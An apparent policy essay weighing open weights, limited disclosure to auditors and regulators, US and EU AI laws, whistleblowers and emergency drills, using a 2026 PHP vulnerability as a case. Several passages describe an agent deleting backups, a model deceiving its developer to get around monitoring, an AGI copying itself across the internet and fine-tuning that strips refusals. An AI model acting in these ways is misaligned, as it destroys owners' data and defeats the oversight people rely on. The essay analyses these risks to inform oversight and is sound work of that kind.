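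In July 2026 Ryan Austin of the security firm Calif began an audit of PHP that OpenAI paid for. With help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, Calif found a way to exploit a flaw in PHP and reported the attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same problem that day, and Google's security company Wiz did so some weeks later (Popular AI's *PHP2Shell* (2026) has a detailed timeline). According to Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026), Calif used only generally available models and thought that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model.

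In 2024, PHP's developers understood the flaw well enough to propose repairs, but they lacked a strong reason to accept the drawbacks of one. A working attack seems to have given them that reason, because they released a repair about ten weeks after it appeared. Outsiders could develop the attack because the code was public.

The repair also depended on secrecy. The finders and PHP's developers planned to give it to the biggest web hosts before publishing it on 22 October. But on 20 October the flaws' identification numbers appeared on social media, and PHP moved the release up to 21 October. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack. On the morning of 21 October the software company Chainguard released a repaired version more than six hours early, and anyone could compare it with the old version to locate the flaws. Many people feared that attackers with AI would do this faster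 than website owners could update. European and British cybersecurity agencies advised organisations to take systems offline.

The leaks did little to help defenders. In *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (2026), Daubois wrote that the rumours were right about how serious the flaws were but wrong about most of the details defenders needed in order to respond. People repeatedly suggested one setting as the solution, but nobody mentioned the temporary measure that helped.

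Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that no mass hacking followed at first, partly because the flaws were hard to exploit. Millions of websites and servers were still unpatched at the end of October. Arghire reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) that attempted attacks did become widespread soon after the release. The first apparent attempt came on 17 October, before any public leak, on a decoy server that Amazon runs to attract attackers. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaw or whether the attempt would have worked on a real server.

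In December, Irei asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the security industry had overreacted. If it did, many organisations took their websites down unnecessarily, which is the harm a mistaken stop does. But the flaws were real, and PHP's developers had to finish the October repair in November, when they fixed seven critical flaws (Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026). The security specialist Katie Moussouris expects many more cases in which several organisations have to coordinate a repair, because researchers using AI are now searching the same widely used code (Moussouris's *PHP2Shell*, 2026).

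These cases support a modest version of premise 5. Publication lets outsiders find faults, but someone usually has to pay them to look, and someone else needs the time and authority to fix what they find. AI can more easily reduce the cost of looking than the need for that time and authority.

A neural network would also be harder to repair than PHP was. PHP's developers could argue about three repairs because they knew what each was likely to break. A network has no faulty line to replace, so its developers might have to retrain it and then test whether they had changed anything else. People may therefore find many more faults in published AI models than they can fix.

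### Releasing a model's weights

More people can study an open-weight model than a closed one, and they can check one another's results, as Goodfire's critics did. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can also correct the model by training it further, without waiting for its developer. And no government can take the model away from all its users in an evening, as one did with Fable 5.

Open weights often come without the training recipe, however, so the public gets the part of the design that is hardest to read.

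An owner who can correct a model can also undo a correction, for example by using a little further training to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. Filters on the developer's servers do not protect a copy running elsewhere. If thousands of products use the same open model, they may also inherit the same fault, as Bostrom feared. Publication could also let a model trained on public text learn how people plan to monitor and stop it.

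A developer can't recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, but it can publish withheld weights later. This is a good reason to wait when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, warned that an AGI would be difficult to shut down or prevent from copying itself across the internet if somebody released all the code needed to run it, and proposed publishing some parts of a design and withholding others.

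The effect of a release also depends on what people can already download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

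If a new closed model turns out to have a dangerous ability, defenders may have only about three months before anyone can download a model that has it too. That is not much longer than the ten weeks it took to repair PHP. The lag for a particular ability could differ considerably from the lag in overall scores. Publishing the weights of a leading model would remove this warning time, whereas publishing a model no better than those already available would have a much smaller downside.

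### Can a leading company still pause?

Because the lag is short, the problem Bostrom raises about pausing seems less like a consequence of openness. The leading companies keep most of their designs secret, yet they lead open-weight models by only about three months. Even with that secrecy, none of them could take the six-month pause in Bostrom's example and be confident of staying ahead. Publishing their designs could still shorten that lead.

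On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model's aims match what people intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues. The company has also stopped releasing new leading models for general use until its filters against misuse improve.

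So some pauses are possible despite competition. But this six-week pause is about a quarter as long as the one Bostrom had in mind, and about half as long as the lag behind closed models that Raschka calculated. A company that accepts a pause of this length may still refuse one of six months.

The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. This fits Bostrom's picture of a race in which one careful developer can do little to slow the others. However, the estimate comes from a model and doesn't account for how well Anthropic uses the time. Six weeks of security work could make its next AI model harder to steal, even if no rival slows down.

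If Anthropic had published the full design of its latest model before the six-week delay, its rivals could have used that time to build on it. Only a few have enough chips to do so, but they are the ones most likely to overtake a company that pauses.

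## Sharing a design with staff, auditors and governments only

A company that will not publish its model's design can still explain it to people it chooses. Bostrom's warning about a narrowing race concerns rivals, and an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement does not become a rival. Premise 5 is therefore easier to defend for limited sharing than for publication, but how much easier depends on who learns the design.

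### Who could receive it

| Recipient | Design knowledge they would need | What they could do with it | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of the company's own staff | Normal behaviour, operating procedures, parts of the training recipe | Notice, diagnose and act at once, if they have the passwords | Potentially everything, including the weights |
| Outside auditors | Behaviour and logs, sometimes the training recipe and weights | Find hidden faults and check the company's explanations | The recipe and any weaknesses they find |
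| Emergency responders | Where the copies run, what depends on them, how to stop them | Shut down one system instead of a whole region | A list of targets for saboteurs |
| Regulators | Test results, incident reports, enough of the recipe to judge both | Demand changes or a withdrawal, where the law allows it | Trade secrets and unrepaired weaknesses |
| Rival laboratories | Descriptions of faults and safety methods | Check their own models for the same fault | Ideas that help them catch up |
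| The public | Behaviour, known risks, incidents, who is in charge | Report odd behaviour and put pressure on companies | Little, if the company leaves out the recipe and ways around its safeguards |

The company's own staff are the easiest to teach. They can work alongside people who already know the system, which is how Naur thought a programmer learns the theory of a program. But they share an employer with the existing experts, so whatever stops the experts from speaking out will probably stop them too.

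How much an outside auditor needs to see depends on the fault. In Anthropic's audit experiment, a researcher identified the saboteurs by reading test conversations, while the agents that looked for a hidden aim relied on the training data and the model's internals. A company could let auditors start with a model's behaviour, then show them how the model was made if they have no other way to check the company's explanation. Auditors' findings also have to reach someone who can switch the system off, because auditors can't do that themselves.

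Emergency responders, such as a national cybersecurity agency or the night shift at a cloud company, need less design knowledge than the other experts but would have to use it fastest. To stop an agent that is deleting backups, they need to know which machines and accounts it runs on, what else will fail if they disconnect those, and whom to call to revoke its permissions. A thief could not build a model from this information, but a saboteur might use it to take down a hospital's software.

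Rival laboratories are the most awkward case because their engineers would understand an explanation, and could profit from it, sooner than anyone else. But a company can often describe a fault without describing the model. When Google published its account of the penalty that had accidentally affected a model's written reasoning, other developers could check their own training for the same mistake without learning how to build Gemini.

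A few outsiders can make a large difference. Suppose again that each informed person has a 30 percent chance of stopping a dangerous system, and that in each organisation a shared cause silences everyone 20 percent of the time. Thirty people in one company then stop the system 80 percent of the time. If there are instead five people in the company and five in a separate organisation, the chance that somebody stops it is:

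1 − (1 − 0.8 × (1 − 0.7^5))^2 = 89 percent

So ten people in two organisations do better than 30 in one. If each of the five outsiders has an independent 1 percent chance per year of leaking the design, the annual chance of a leak is about 5 percent, whereas publishing the design makes disclosure certain. These numbers are invented. The advantage disappears if the outsiders can't stop the system or get someone else to stop it, and most current laws don't give them that power.

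### What the law requires

The table shows what the main measures in Europe and the United States provide as of December 2026.

| Measure | What developers share | Who receives it | Can the recipient order a stop? | Protection for whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | What the system can and can't do, and how to halt it | The people who oversee it | They can halt the system they oversee | Yes, under an EU directive |
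| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Safety plans, model reports, serious incidents; more on request | The European Commission | The Commission can request a withdrawal and fine a company that refuses | Yes, under the same directive |
| California's SB 53 | Safety plans and model reports; incidents and internal risks in confidence | The public; the state's emergency office | No | Yes, for staff who handle critical risks |
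| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same, plus owners and contacts | The public; a state financial regulator | No | None in the act |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Early access to a model, voluntarily | The federal government and partners | No | None in the order |

The EU's AI Act comes close to writing premises 1 and 2 into law. Its human oversight rule, *Article 14* in the European Commission's current text, covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers must build these systems so that overseers can understand their capacities and limitations, spot malfunctions, and interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure. The system must then halt "in a safe state", a requirement the shutdown button at Chernobyl would not have met.

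Article 14 requires less understanding than premise 2 does. An overseer must know what the system can do, which is mostly knowledge of its behaviour, but doesn't need to know how its developers trained it. The article also doesn't specify how many people must understand the system. It sets a number of people only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it, though lawmakers can waive this requirement for the police and border control.

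*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) notes that the Act requires a way to deactivate a system but doesn't address the possibility that a system escapes human control. It also calls the practical effectiveness of deactivation mechanisms debatable. A more ordinary problem is that the overseer may do the job poorly. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that too many people stop worrying about an AI system once a human oversees it, even though people often can't tell how a model reached its result. The Act does require developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

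Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. An amendment in July 2026 moved the deadline for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and the amended timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. Some systems have until 2028.

Other parts of the Act cover general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots. A developer can show that it complies by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. Under the code's safety chapter, developers of the most powerful models send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm, and the public sees at most summaries of what they submit.

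The Commission can also request a developer's documentation under *Article 91*, as reproduced by Springlex. Under *Article 92* in the European Commission's text, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself, and the Commission may appoint independent experts and request access that includes the source code. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that draft procedural rules would extend this access to the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. This matters because source code reveals little about what a trained network computes.

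Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Act allows fines for refusing. Since these powers took effect in August 2026, the Commission has been the only outsider in the table that can both study the design of a leading model and push its developer to take the model off the market.

The procedure suits a fault that lasts months better than one that lasts hours. The Commission must give reasons and set a deadline when it asks for access, and the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. Withdrawal and recall are remedies for products on the market, so they don't obviously fit a model that a company only uses internally.

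### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful oversight, or a model that evades control. With each new model, these developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators were involved. They may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security.

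California's Office of Emergency Services receives other information in confidence. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send it a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries give at least one outside body a view of internal deployment. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

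The office would learn little that it could use in an emergency. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve harm that has already happened, such as a loss of control that injures somebody. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The report must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved, but it doesn't have to include where the copies run or how to stop them.

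The office also cannot order a developer to stop a model. It can pass the report to other agencies, and the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. An agent that deleted a company's backups would not normally count as an incident.

New York's RAISE Act copies much of this. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the act, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe one has occurred. Developers report to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and each repeated violation can cost them up to $3 million.

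Large developers must also give the office the names of three contacts, so that it can call another if the first doesn't answer. These people are responsible for answering inquiries, but the act doesn't require any of them to know how to stop a model. The penalty for operating without filing this information is $1,000 a day, which a company with half a billion dollars in revenue could easily afford. An earlier version of the act would have required outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but the final version does not.

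Both states' laws may also miss some of the most advanced models. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If so, neither law's reporting duties would apply to those models. California's Department of Technology has to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definition.

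### The secret federal framework

The US government has asked for early access to models instead of explanations of them. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA uses these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose.

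Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out any licensing requirement. In thirty days, officials could learn a good deal about how a model behaves, at least when it hacks. The order doesn't call for developers to explain how they trained the model, and it gives officials no power to stop the model. Ten days later, the government had to use export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

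Officials finished the detailed framework by their 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or say who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). A month later, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon handed over 132 pages of records, which the AI researcher Gary Marcus called only "very partly" revealing in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

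The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November that the government had declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) cites the government's index, which lists 30 withheld records totaling 60 pages, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

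There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to hide an ability, and attackers could use information about which systems a model can break into. It is less clear why the public shouldn't know which companies take part or what law the framework is based on.

The state can therefore learn things about a model that the public can't, under rules the public can't see either. This gives a second organisation knowledge of the model's behaviour, as premise 5 recommends. But if officials and companies make the same mistake, few outsiders could notice. Allen argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release their products. He works for the group that is suing, and outsiders don't have the documents needed to check his claim.

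Britain wants international rules that would make more of this public. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Governments have not yet negotiated who would receive the disclosures or whether the recipients could stop an AI system.

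### Whistleblowers

A whistleblower can offer something that an official report can't, because a person who understands a system can answer questions about it.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors, or a colleague with the power to investigate if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or has broken the law. If an employee shows in court that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send whoever uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

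These protections don't cover an engineer who works on training and notices something odd, although California's general whistleblower law still applies if they report a violation. So the people who know most about how a model came to behave as it does may have less protection than those who write the risk assessments. The new protections also don't cover going to a journalist.

*Article 87* of the EU's AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, extends the general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. Protection from retaliation for people who report such breaches began only on 2 August 2026, according to a Commission statement in the Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. It is unclear whether the protection covers risks that come only from internal deployment, according to the website artificialintelligenceact.eu. Whistleblowers matter most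 for models deployed internally, because customers don't see them.

The AI Office's reporting tool is also slow. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office confirms receipt within seven working days, decides within 14 whether the case belongs to it, and reports on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. That may be soon enough for a model with a hidden loyalty that nobody has yet activated, but an engineer who discovers that an agent is destroying data needs to reach someone immediately, even outside working hours.

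### Can auditors stay independent?

In *AI On the Internet Should Be Transparent* (2023), Hibbard rejected a proposal that outside auditors verify AI systems and keep the details from the public so that criminals could not use them. He thought it too dangerous to trust any small group when control of humanity was at stake. He pointed to regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the industry they are supposed to control.

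Hibbard wanted companies to publish their source code, design documents, training procedures, and the goals and instructions they give their systems. He proposed that countries deny internet access to any AI system that talked to the public without meeting this standard. He admitted that this was an enormous amount of information, but an auditor would have to analyse it all anyway, and he believed public analysis would be more thorough. Heartbleed is a reason to doubt this, since the flaw was in OpenSSL's public code for two years before anyone reported it.

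He gave no examples of capture, but the 737 MAX provides one. The FAA lets some Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf, and the House committee documented several cases in which those employees failed to protect the agency's interests. An AI auditor that depends on a company for access and hopes for another contract has a similar reason to be lenient. If the details are secret, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether an audit was thorough.

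A country can have several auditors, make them independent and inspect their work. The United States did much of this for financial auditing after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting and other services than for the audit. Congress barred auditors from selling many such services to the companies they audit, and created a board to inspect audit firms. Bad audits still happen, but firms now have to expect that inspectors will check their files.

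Something similar could work for AI. A regulator could choose the auditor and pay it from a common fund, so that no company is the auditor's customer. New York will charge large developers a share of the cost of running its new office once the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Two teams could examine the same model without seeing each other's results. Inspectors could also slip in a model with a planted fault, as researchers do in auditing games, and see which auditors find it.

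None of this removes the shortage of skilled people. Many people who can audit a leading model have worked for companies that make them, or may want to. Each additional auditor could also leak the design. If every finding stays secret, the public has to trust the inspectors just as it previously had to trust the auditors.

Publishing auditors' findings, but not the design, would meet much of Hibbard's objection. An auditor could state what it had access to, how long it had, what it found and whether the company fixed any problems, while leaving out the training recipe and any weakness that attackers could still exploit. SB 53 requires a developer to summarise how far outsiders took part in its risk assessments, but not to publish the outsiders' reports or say what it refused to show them.

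### Plans and drills

Under all of these arrangements, a recipient could have complete documentation of a model and still be unable to help. A useful test is whether the recipient could choose a sensible response to a real fault before the harm became irreversible.

In the earlier example, the last backup disappears after 10 hours, and a team that skips the diagnosis can shut the agent down in 6. If the team first spends 5 hours finding the emergency plan and working out what it means, it shuts the agent down after 11 hours, too late to save any backup. If practice has cut those 5 hours to 1, it shuts the agent down after 7 hours, while the last backup still exists.

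SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but neither requires them to rehearse the response. US nuclear plants, by contrast, must hold an emergency exercise with state and local authorities about every two years, so the people who would have to respond have at least met and practiced contacting one another.

No published exercise seems to have tested whether outsiders could use what an AI company had disclosed to stop or correct its system in time. RAND's exercises came closest, but the players discussed an imaginary crisis and had no company's design documents. The withdrawal of Fable 5 wasn't a test either, because Anthropic's own staff switched the models off. The PHP leaks, which involved ordinary software, are a discouraging hint because the rumours did little to help defenders.

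A company could run the missing test fairly cheaply. It would set up a copy of an agent on dummy data, plant a fault and call in outside teams at night without warning. One group of teams would have only the documents the law requires, a second would have the full operating procedures, and a third would have the procedures and would also have spent a week working with the company's engineers. The company would time how long each team took to notice, diagnose, decide and act. If Naur was right, the week with the engineers would help far more than the extra documents.

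To study a model in more depth, outsiders also need computers to run it on. SB 53 calls for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would include staff to train and support its users. The plan is due by January 2027, but that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.
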